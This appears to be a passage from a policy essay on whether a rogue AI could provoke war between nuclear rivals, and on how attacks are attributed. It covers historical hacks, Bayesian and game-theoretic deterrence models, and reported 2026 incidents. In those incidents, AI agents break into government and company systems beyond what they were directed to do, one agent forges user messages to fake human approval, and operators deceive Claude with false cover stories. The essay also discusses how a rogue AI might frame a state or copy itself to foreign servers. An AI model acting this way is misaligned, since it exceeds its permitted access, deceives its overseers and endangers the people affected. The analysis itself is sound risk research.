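The two authors concede that cyberattacks are the greatest uncertainty, and they warn that anything resembling an attack on nuclear command networks could start a cycle of escalation. An AI searching such a network for spare servers could look like an attack. They also accept that very fast progress in AI could leave one state exposed for a time before it can adapt. A breakthrough in analysing existing satellite data might give no outward sign, so A could not be sure that B had not made one. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, goes further and argues that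 a large enough lead in AI could remove the restraint that nuclear weapons have imposed since the late 1950s.

A government that fears such a breakthrough, real or not, may drive its mobile launchers faster, communicate with them less, or let more junior officers decide to launch. Winter-Levy notes that each of these measures protects the force but makes an accident more likely. C might therefore increase the danger just by convincing A that B's AI was very good.

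### Wars need something to fight over

Winter-Levy also says that contests between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which cares more about the outcome. This suggests another reason to doubt that an outsider could start a war. States fight over territory, the survival of a government or some other serious dispute, and a provocation by the outsider does not create such a dispute.

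The political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" shows why even a serious dispute need not lead to fighting. Suppose that A and B both claim a province that each values at 100. A would have a 60% chance of winning it in a war, and fighting would cost each side 20. From a war, A can expect

$$0.6 \times 100 - 20 = 40$$

and B can expect 20. Any settlement that gives A between 40 and 80 of the province's value, and B the rest, is better for both than fighting. If the war might become nuclear, the costs are so high that almost any settlement is better.

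Fearon gives two main explanations for why wars happen anyway. States misjudge each other's strength or resolve, which each has reason to misrepresent, and they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. C's provocation does not change the province or the two armies, so it can work only by changing what A and B believe about each other, which is difficult if they are on good terms.

In February 2009, a British and a French submarine, both built to carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic, and neither government treated the collision as an attack. Older cases suggest that a state's response depends partly on its existing relationship with the other state. Austria-Hungary did not attack Italy, its ally, after an Italian anarchist killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria in 1898, but it attacked Serbia, its enemy, after a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to its throne in 1914. The comparison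 is imperfect because Serbian officers had helped to arm the 1914 assassins, but years of hostility also made Austria-Hungary much readier to use the killing as grounds for war.

A plotter can get round this protection by waiting for a crisis. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) describes disputes between the United States and China over Taiwan and trade as lingering even as Trump and Xi met in Washington. If two rivals spend two weeks of each year in a severe crisis, an accident at a random time has about a 4% chance of falling in those weeks, but C can always choose to act then. Accidents may also cluster in crises and wars, because armed forces do more when they are fighting or expect to. For example, the false report about the Chinese ship circulated during the war with Iran.

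A sceptic can answer that two states in a severe crisis may fight even without C. If the risk of war is 5% and C's provocation raises it to 8%, the dispute accounts for more of the danger than the AI does. That seems right, and it is a good argument for settling disputes, but 3 percentage points would still be a very large risk for one AI to add.

### An enemy of both sides

The remaining argument is that an AI outside anyone's control threatens both rivals, so they have reason to work against it together. Chinese officials have often supported the premise in public, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the Security Council that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to stop it at critical moments. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called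 for measures to "forestall loss of control". The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) reports that he also called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. MIRI, an American research institute that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has an interest in finding such signals promising, but the statements themselves are on the public record.

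The two governments have also begun to set up ways to discuss the problem. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they agreed to create an AI safety channel, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

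These agreements are weaker evidence than they seem. Singer points out that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, because neither would have considered allowing it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the November understanding would work. At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Most importantly, a government that generally wants to keep AI under control may behave quite differently when an AI from its rival's country blinds its radars.

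One difficulty is that the United States and China already distrust each other's motives, so each may suspect the other of controlling the AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts that in earlier talks the United States complained about the misuse of AI, "including by China", and China objected to American limits on chip exports. Even in his speech on keeping AI under control, Xi complained about countries that put their own security above that of others.

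Cooperation would require each side to give something away. To help find C, A might have to reveal which of its networks C had entered, and so show B where they were weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting rid of C is worth 8 to each state and requires both to share what they know. If only one shares, it loses 5 and the other gains 3. If neither shares, nothing changes. With $q$ as A's estimate of the chance that B will share, A does better by sharing when

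$$8q - 5(1-q) > 3q, \quad \text{that is, when } q > 0.5$$

Two governments that both want to get rid of C may therefore stay silent because each doubts that the other will share. The argument from common interest gets stronger as C becomes more dangerous. If getting rid of C is worth 18, A should share even if it thinks the chance that B will share is only slightly above one in four.

State B may also hope to gain from the rogue AI, C. If C is doing most of its damage in state A, B has a reason to delay cooperating, and B's intelligence services might want a copy of an AI that can enter A's military networks. A common danger is a good reason to cooperate only if both states think they are in similar danger.

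### Evidence that would count against the sceptics

Singer's view would be seriously weakened if a nuclear power gave an AI authority to launch, or if a leader used force because of forged evidence without having it checked. A forgery that led only to angry statements would not be enough. The best place to look for such cases is the record of how governments have responded to real cyberattacks and border attacks.

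The clearest evidence against Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument would be a reliable way to track all of a rival's missile submarines, or a cyberattack that could stop a nuclear power from communicating with its forces. Governments would keep either secret as long as they could, but outsiders might notice the rival dispersing its launchers, building many more warheads or giving junior officers authority to fire them.

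A war between two states with no serious quarrel would refute the argument from political context, but it is unreasonable to require such a case, because a competent plotter would choose states that already had a quarrel. A more informative case would be one in which two rivals were settling a crisis and an outsider's act brought them back to the edge of war.

The new channel between Washington and Beijing could test the argument from common interest. An AI built in one country might break into important networks in the other. If the first country's government then refused to share what it knew, sheltered the AI or copied it for its own use, the shared danger would not have been enough to make the two governments cooperate.

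## Whether the attacker could be identified in time

Cyberattacks can set A against B only if A blames B, which is less likely if A's investigators identify the real attacker first. Past cases suggest that this takes days or weeks. But a government facing a missile alarm has only minutes to respond, and in a crisis A's air force could bomb B's hackers on the day of the attack.

### Machine, software, operator and order

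Investigators have to answer four questions, using different evidence for each.

| Layer | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Which computers did the attack come from? | Internet addresses, network logs |
| Software | Which program or AI model did the work? | Code, tools, characteristic mistakes |
| Operator | Who was running it? | Accounts, payments, working hours |
| Order | Who, if anyone, told the operator to attack? | Intercepted messages, informers, motive |

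Investigators can correctly trace an attack to its source computers and still misidentify who was behind it. In 2009 researchers traced GhostNet, a worldwide spying operation, to computers in China. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) note in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that the researchers could not rule out another state working from inside China to mislead them.

Suppose that C, the runaway AI in the earlier story, has broken into A's radar network. A's investigators trace the intrusion to a data centre in B and recognise a model that a company in B built. They find no real customer behind the account that rented the servers, and no order to attack in weeks of intercepted messages between B's generals. They should expect this if C acted alone, since nobody would have given an order, but they should expect much the same if a general gave the order in person and the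 operators paid through a false account.

B can't easily settle the matter, because it can't prove that a conversation never took place. It can hand over C's logs, but A may suspect B of editing them. A's officials will also remember that states have invented lone culprits before. In 2016 "Guccifer 2.0", supposedly a Romanian hacker working alone, claimed to have broken into the servers of the US Democratic Party's national committee. American authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies had invented him. Panda expects that even if a rogue AI were detected, frightened leaders deep in a crisis might think it was their adversary's weapon.

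Skill used to help identify an attacker, because only governments could afford the best hackers. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported on eight months of misuse of its AI and found that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals (CyberScoop, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) noted that humans in such attacks often oversaw the work and did little of it themselves. When people type less, investigators get fewer clues from human habits, such as office hours or the spelling mistakes of a particular language.

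### Teenagers who looked like Iraq

On 1 February 1998 someone began breaking into unclassified computers at American military bases. The United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf and seemed close to attacking Iraq, which had closed several sites to UN weapons inspectors. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, officials suspected Iraq because the intruders had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the only gateways into Iraq. The intruders had also targeted logistics and accounting systems that the military needed to deploy its troops.

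The Pentagon put staff on 24-hour shifts, and Baliga and colleagues recount that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. It is unclear how firmly officials believed the Iraqi theory. The Register later wrote that the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, and others had become convinced of it. In *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998), Hamre said that after about a week officials thought ordinary hackers were probably responsible, but could not be sure because of the "overseas element". He said this after the case was solved, so he may have remembered more doubt about the Iraqi theory than officials had at the time.

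Investigators got a court order to intercept the intruders' data. On 25 February they searched the homes of two teenagers in California, who confessed, according to an FBI memo in the National Security Archive. The boys told the agents about an older teenager in Israel who had been guiding them. The case, which investigators called Solar Sunrise, had taken 24 days. Two days before the searches, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, had reached an agreement with Iraq on inspections, so the worst of the crisis was over before anyone knew that Iraq was not behind the intrusions.

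The confessions identified the operators and made it easy to believe that no government had given an order, because the agents could question the boys, meet their families and search their rooms. If C confessed to acting alone, A would have much less reason to believe it, since B could have told C what to say.

### The forged North Korean fingerprint

Hackers attacked the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. Their malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, disrupted the internet connection, the broadcast systems and the Games' website. Many spectators could not print their tickets, and their seats stayed empty.

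Four days later, analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky found what looked like proof of North Korean involvement. They explain on the company's research site, Securelist, that programs built with Microsoft's standard tools usually contain a "Rich header", a hidden list of the tools that produced them. The header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea.

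The analysts thought this was too good to be true, so they compared the header with the rest of the program. According to the header, the program was built with Visual Studio 6, a programming kit from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that kit came out, and its start-up code came from the 2010 version. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus malware. The forgers had also made a mistake. Hours after the attack, someone in France uploaded a second version of the malware to a virus-scanning service, and this version still had a header that appeared genuine.

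Kaspersky published its findings on 8 March, almost four weeks after the attack. Vitaly Kamluk, one of its researchers, said attribution was "getting impossible" (Reuters, *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*). Exposing the forgery weakened the case against North Korea but did not establish who was responsible.

American intelligence officials attributed the attack sooner. By 25 February, 16 days after it, they had told the Washington Post anonymously that Russian military intelligence was responsible and had used North Korean internet addresses, according to SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018). The formal accusation came in an indictment dated 15 October 2020, two years and eight months after the ceremony, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide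 Deployment of* (2020).

A government deciding whether to retaliate only needs to satisfy itself about who attacked. But to persuade allies, or to convince a rival that the rival has been framed, it may need evidence it can show them. In *Russians Hacked the Olympics*, the security expert Schneier (2018) pointed out that the American evidence was classified, so outsiders could not check it.

Schneier also doubted the usual explanation, that Russia wanted revenge for a doping ban. Schneier thought that if the hackers were trying to frame North Korea, they more likely hoped to disrupt something between the two Koreas and the United States. That would make the attack a small attempt at a catalytic crisis, but Schneier admitted to guessing, and the indictment mentions the doping ban. The timing was also poor for such a plot, because the two Koreas marched into the stadium together at the ceremony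 and South Korea had little wish to blame the North.

### A Chinese operation with an American model

In November 2025 Anthropic described a case in which one state directed an AI developed in another. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and then took ten days to map its extent.

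Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. People also chose the targets and decided which data to take.

A victim who had identified only the software would have traced the attack to Anthropic, an American company. Tracing it to China would have required knowing who was behind the accounts, and Anthropic was in the best position to find out. The Express Tribune reported that several analysts criticised the company for not releasing the technical evidence others would need to check its attribution. A government that distrusts the United States might not accept an American firm's word that China was to blame.

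The operators had also lied to Claude, claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. A victim who captured one of these agents and read its instructions would have found a false account of who was giving the orders. A's investigators should therefore be careful about trusting any instructions they find in C.

In this case there was at least a company with records to examine, but a self-sovereign AI that had copied itself to rented servers might leave no such records with its developer.

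### How often investigators trace deadly attacks

The best statistical evidence that attackers can be identified comes from terrorism. In 2013 the political scientists Lieber and Press studied whether a state could give terrorists a nuclear weapon and stay anonymous, using a database of more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, investigators had identified the group responsible for 40% of the attacks that killed up to four people and 73% of those that killed more than 100. For attacks that killed ten or more people on the soil of the United States or a major ally, the figure was 97%.

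Lieber and Press explain the pattern by arguing that governments search harder when more people have died, and they expect that a nuclear attack would set off the largest search in history. In their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, they add that investigators succeed mostly through phone intercepts, informers and tips from allies, and less through laboratory analysis. Once investigators have identified the group, they have a short list of possible sponsors to check, because few states sponsor terrorists and most groups have only one or two sponsors.

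This is good evidence that a human group which killed many people to start a war would eventually be identified. It is weaker evidence that the group would be identified in time, because the percentages count all solved cases, however long they took. It's also unclear how these figures apply to a cyberattack on a radar network. Such an attack might kill nobody, like the attacks that investigators solve least often, but a government would be unlikely to treat it as a minor crime. Nobody died in Solar Sunrise, yet investigators worked on it around the clock, which suggests that fear can prompt as much effort as casualties do.

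The short list of possible sponsors is a bigger problem. It works for terrorists because a group with a known sponsor usually has that sponsor's help. If A's investigators apply the same reasoning to C, they will list the state that developed it and the state that hosts it. Either could be B, and neither need have ordered anything. This reasoning is good at exposing hidden sponsors, but investigators who rely on it will tend to find a sponsor even when there is none.

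### One clue in a calm week and in a crisis

Suppose A's investigators have established only that the attack came from a data centre in B. The probability of that evidence, again using invented numbers, is 0.5 if B's government ordered the attack, because its hackers might have preferred to work through another country. It is 0.1 if some other group was responsible, and 0.9 if an AI running in the data centre acted alone.

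How guilty B now looks depends on what A's leaders believed beforehand. In a crisis, they might give B a 60% chance of being behind any serious attack, another group 30% and an AI acting alone 10%. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{B ordered it} \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.30}{0.42} \approx 71\%$$

In a calm week they might start with 10% for B, 60% for another group and 30% for an AI. The same evidence then gives

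$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.05}{0.38} \approx 13\%$$

| Explanation | Crisis: before | Crisis: after | Calm: before | Calm: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ordered it | 60% | 71% | 10% | 13% |
| Another group did it | 30% | 7% | 60% | 16% |
| An AI acted alone | 10% | 21% | 30% | 71% |

The investigators did the same work in both weeks and made no mistakes. Their discovery mainly makes the other group less likely to be the attacker, and hardly changes the case against B. The discovery was almost twice as likely if an AI was responsible as if B was, but leaders who began by thinking B six times as likely as an AI still think B more than three times as likely. If they had never considered that an AI could act alone, and had instead divided its 10% between B and the other group in proportion to how likely each seemed, they would now be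 91% sure of B's guilt.

A's spies could look for the order itself. Suppose they search everything they have intercepted from B and find nothing. If the search had only a 20% chance of finding a real order, the probability that B is guilty in the crisis case falls from 71% to 67%. For it to fall to 50%, the search would need a 60% chance of finding one. Few governments can be that confident of finding an order that perhaps three people in B's capital would know about.

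### Deterrence with several suspects

Potential attackers also know that A may blame the wrong one. Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this affects them.

The model has one defender and any number of potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to take it. The defender doesn't see what happened. It receives a signal, which stands for all the evidence it has, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The signal can mislead it in three ways:

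- A false alarm makes it see an attack that did not happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian intrusion that turned out to be a security test.
- A detection failure makes it miss a real attack. Iran blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers while the Stuxnet worm was wrecking its centrifuges.
- Misidentification makes it suspect the wrong attacker, as in Solar Sunrise.

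An attacker gains $x$ from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains $y$ from retaliating, but loses 1 if its target was innocent. If $\beta$ is the probability, given the signal, that a suspect is guilty, the defender retaliates when

$$y > 1 - \beta$$

With $y = 0.3$, for example, A must be more than 70% sure. The leaders in the crisis example, at 71%, would retaliate against B, but those in the calm week would not. A potential attacker attacks when $x$ is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence, because a state that may suffer retaliation even when it has done nothing has less to lose by attacking.

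The main result is that attackers can hide behind one another. If B and another state, D, attack equally often and leave the same traces, each is responsible for half the attacks. If D starts attacking three times as often, the chance that B is behind any given attack falls to 25%. B then runs less risk of retaliation, so it attacks more often too. Wolitzky told MIT News that a country whose first instinct is always to hit back at Russia and China lets North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

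This does not lead to ever more attacks. The model provably has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies that nobody has a reason to change. Suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes compared with the others. The attackers cannot all come under less suspicion at once, so whichever increases its attacks the most faces more retaliation and has to hold back.

An extension of the model covers false flags. An attacker does best to imitate a state that is aggressive and easy to imitate. Less obviously, it also does better to imitate a state whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence pointing to such a state is usually right. North Korea, already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures, was therefore a good state for the Olympic hackers to imitate. An AI that wanted to frame a state would have the same reasons to choose one with a bad reputation and recognisable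 habits.

### When better detection makes matters worse

In this model, the defender always benefits from reducing false alarms, or from catching more attacks of every kind without getting worse at telling them apart. It also always benefits from catching attacks it used to miss, provided it always identifies the culprits correctly. But two other kinds of improvement can lead to more attacks.

One is detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify. In the paper's example, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest always look Israeli. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi. When Iran sees an apparently Israeli attack, it is therefore 76% sure that Israel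 is guilty, which is just enough for it to retaliate.

Iran then installs better sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. It can no longer be sure who is behind an apparently Saudi attack, so it stops retaliating after those. Saudi Arabia attacks more often as a result. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran also becomes less sure who is behind apparently Israeli attacks. In the end Iran never retaliates, so it deters neither country, and both attack at every opportunity.

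The other harmful improvement is making strong evidence even stronger. Suppose the United States retaliates against some apparent attacks from North Korean servers, a few of which may be false alarms. It then learns to recognize a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a third of the attacks it detects. The United States is certain that North Korea is responsible for those attacks. But American officials begin to suspect a false alarm whenever the code is missing, and in those cases they retaliate half as often as before. In the paper's example, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 25% to 33%.

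A could easily make the first of these mistakes with rogue AI. New sensors might reveal many intrusions by autonomous agents that A had never noticed, while its investigators could trace them only as far as data centres in B. From then on, evidence that would once have pointed to B's hackers would be just as likely to point to a stray AI.

### An attacker that cannot be deterred

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* allows for an attacker so aggressive that no retaliation would stop it, and a rogue AI could be one. Such an AI attacks whenever it can, which makes it harder to tell who is behind any other attack. Suppose A retaliates against B only when it is more than 75% sure that B is responsible. If other groups make two attacks a year that look like B's, B can make six without A becoming sure enough to retaliate. If a rogue AI adds another two, B can make twelve. A would then face eight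 more attacks a year, two by the AI and six by B.

Two other assumptions of the model do not fit C. The first is that the defender can aim its retaliation at one attacker and gain something by hitting the right one. A cannot hit C without also hitting the countries that host it. The second is that the defender correctly estimates how often each suspect attacks. Governments have decades of experience with one another's hackers but almost none with AI systems that act alone.

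The model's most important assumption is that no attacker cares whether the defender retaliates against somebody else. In a catalytic war, the plotter attacks in order to provoke that retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C gains 1 from a successful plot and loses 0.2 on every attempt. C will then try whenever it thinks the chance that A will hit B is above 20%. In the original model, a defender that is quicker to retaliate always suffers fewer attacks. Here, being quicker to hit B encourages C, and A's best protection against C is a reputation for waiting until it is sure who attacked.

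B's hackers may take advantage of that reputation. The authors find that a defender that can commit to a policy in advance should retaliate more after some signals but may do better to retaliate less after very ambiguous ones. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn that hitting back after every attack risks punishing the wrong party and could lead to a catastrophic conflict. They were writing about states, but their advice also suits a world with rogue AI quite well.

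*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour, and that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share the incentives this relies on. But a rogue AI that wants to keep its servers has something to lose, so it may be possible to deter it. A cannot credibly threaten those servers, though, until it has found them.

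The model also leaves out time, since the defender sees one signal and must decide at once. But in February 1998 American officials could keep investigating, and they had two confessions within a month.

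## Whether a government would believe that an AI acted alone

Suppose A's investigators have traced the attack on its radars to C, and B's government replies, "It was the AI. Nobody here ordered it." B would say this if C had acted alone, but it would almost certainly also say it if one of its generals had given the order, because it is the best excuse B has. A should therefore hardly change its mind because of B's reply.

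B can be more convincing if it does something that a guilty government would find much harder to do.

### What a guilty government would find hard to do

B could offer to open C's logs, the records of what the AI did and what instructions it received. Let $v$ be what B gains if A believes it. Let $k_I$ be the cost of opening the logs if B is innocent and $k_G$ the cost if B is guilty. The offer tells A something when

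$$k_I < v < k_G$$

In an example with invented numbers, an innocent B might lose 10 by opening its logs, because A would learn how the AI works. A guilty B might lose 60, because the real logs contain the order and forged ones might contradict A's own records. If being believed is worth 40, only an innocent B will open the logs. But if A's bombers are about to take off, being believed might be worth 100, and a guilty B would then risk opening forged logs. The same offer is therefore weaker evidence of innocence in a severe crisis, when an innocent B most needs to be believed. B would have to offer something even harder for a liar to do, such as letting A's engineers copy the records directly from the servers.

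Unaltered logs can also mislead. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss about AI?"), a 2026 essay by the commentator Wang Zhiyuan on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a count by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 1,664 cases of AI systems slipping out of control between February and 9 August 2026. In some, an agent forged messages from its user to make it look as if a person had approved its actions. If C had done this, its logs would contain an order that nobody gave, and an innocent B would have to hand A what looked like proof of guilt.

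Prompt disclosure is harder to fake. If B reports C's break-in before A has noticed it, A has good reason to believe B, because a government that had ordered a secret attack would rarely draw attention to it. A report made after A starts investigating is much less convincing, because by then a guilty B might claim an accident to avoid a worse charge.

Shutting C down would stop the damage, but it is weaker evidence of innocence. B loses a valuable system whether or not it ordered the attack, and A cannot check that B has deleted every copy. A may also doubt that C was ever out of control if B stops it within the hour, yet suspect that B isn't trying if C has copied itself to servers abroad and B cannot stop it.

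A might also be reassured if C had damaged B's own networks, but such damage may only mean that B's own attack got out of hand. In 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The United States later charged officers of Russian military intelligence, which it also blamed for the Olympic hack, with the attack.

### Why an innocent government might say nothing

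The company that built the AI will often know about an incident before its government does, but it has reasons to delay reporting it. Admitting to a break-in can bring a police investigation and lawsuits. The company may also be unsure what happened. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff found one intrusion by looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A company that reports early will probably get some details wrong, and a suspicious rival government may think each correction is a lie.

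B's government has further reasons to stay silent. Admitting the incident would reveal to A that B's government has lost control of a powerful system, and what that system can do. A might also believe the admission that the attack came from B but reject the claim that nobody ordered it.

If A has noticed nothing, B will be tempted to wait. Suppose that admitting the incident would do B 10 units of harm and that being caught hiding it would do 40. Silence then looks better to B as long as it puts the chance of being caught below 25%. But if A does find out, B will have lost its best evidence that it didn't order the attack, and A will have trouble telling whether B ordered the attack or only hid it.

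### The excuse as cover

If governments come to accept that AI systems sometimes attack on their own, a government could blame an AI for an attack by its own hackers. Vladimir Putin offered a similar explanation in June 2017, after American intelligence agencies had accused Russia of interfering in the 2016 US election. He denied that the Russian state was involved but suggested that patriotic private hackers might have acted by themselves. An AI would be more convenient to blame than a person, because the accused government could delete it and it has no friends or relatives for the attacked state to question.

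One of B's generals could give C a broad task and few limits, knowing roughly what it was likely to attack, and B could later say truthfully that nobody had ordered that attack. For A's purposes, C would not have acted alone, but A could search all of B's messages without finding an order.

To use this excuse, however, B has to admit that it cannot control its own technology, and A can then demand compensation, inspections or a say in how B's companies test their models. The excuse will also be less convincing if B uses it again.

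It would not necessarily clear B under international law either. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. By the same reasoning, once B's government knew that C was loose in A's networks, it would owe A a warning. If it gave none, A could hold B responsible without proving that B had ordered anything. This would not work if the company had not told B's government about C.

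Government A might accept government B's excuse that an AI acted alone, even if A doubts it, because A would rather not fight. Deniability helped Cold War patrons back down, and blaming the AI could help A and B do the same. But B's hackers might then learn that the excuse works and use it again.

Over time, A could look at which targets the supposed accidents hit. Agents that stray while doing ordinary work should end up in many different networks, most of them of no military interest. If every supposed accident hit a network that B's generals would have chosen, A should stop believing that they were accidents.

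### Ninety-seven days in Australia

The first real evidence dates from 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent obtained non-public files and wrote to the server, but neither OpenAI nor the government has found any sign that it saw patients' records.

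Australia did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it in August, while reviewing its models' earlier activity, and in September told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave many of the dates at a press conference in New York (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports when OpenAI learned of the breach, and Information Age reconstructed the government's side from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament.

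| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI becomes aware of the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cybersecurity centre | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 93 |
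| 23 September | Albanese makes it public | 97 |

For 54 days, nobody responsible for the agent or the portal knew about the breach. OpenAI then knew for 30 days before it told anyone in Australia. It told ABC News that it had been checking the facts and working out what information the agent had accessed (*'Extreme concern'*, 2026). The Australian government accounted for the remaining 13 days. OpenAI had emailed its warning to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, adds that the email was five paragraphs long and that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

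Albanese blamed OpenAI. He phoned its chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain about the breach and the late warning, set up a taskforce, and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the breach unacceptable but described its impact as "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

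OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help governments and developers work out how to disclose such incidents. It also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Kwon was making the "it was the AI" claim on behalf of a company rather than a state.

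Australia's government seems to have believed that an AI acted alone, and had good reasons to. OpenAI reported a breach that Australia had missed, which a guilty party probably would not have done. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email. Neither OpenAI nor Washington had an obvious reason to break into a website for figures on Australian health spending. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face in July, so Australians already knew that AI models did such things. Even so, a journalist at Albanese's press conference asked whether a state was behind the intrusion.

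Outsiders had less evidence, because neither OpenAI nor the government had published the agent's logs. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the agent might not have needed to hack anything. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term". A few days later, ministers released an email from OpenAI that weakens these doubts. In it, the company says that its model read internal program files and created a small test file on the server. But for several days experts disagreed about whether there had been an attack, even though the company responsible had confessed.

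### The other intrusions of 2026

Hugging Face was in a position more like A's, because it found the intruder itself and had to call the police without knowing whose it was. According to Huxiu, the episode took place on 8–13 July and involved about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents, some 700 of which got onto the internet, and the agents took private data. OpenAI later published a 37-page report. TechSpot mentions a US Senate investigation in which Senator Josh Hawley demanded answers from Altman by 1 October. The case shows how an unidentified AI intruder looks to its victim, but it is little guide to how a government would respond, because Hugging Face could call the police but had no military options.

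In August Anthropic caught its own agents attacking another organisation's systems. The attacks went on for hours after Anthropic's logs had shown that the target was off limits, according to the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*. Nobody acted on that information in time. A government told to stop a rogue AI immediately might likewise really need several hours, and the government making the demand would probably take the delay for defiance.

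Outside researchers noticed some of the activity themselves. In September Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, used public records to link OpenAI's agents to attempted attacks in May and June on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a digital library at the University of New Mexico, and the website Data USA. Martin reports that OpenAI replied that much of this overlapped with cases it was already investigating, and that its review would take months.

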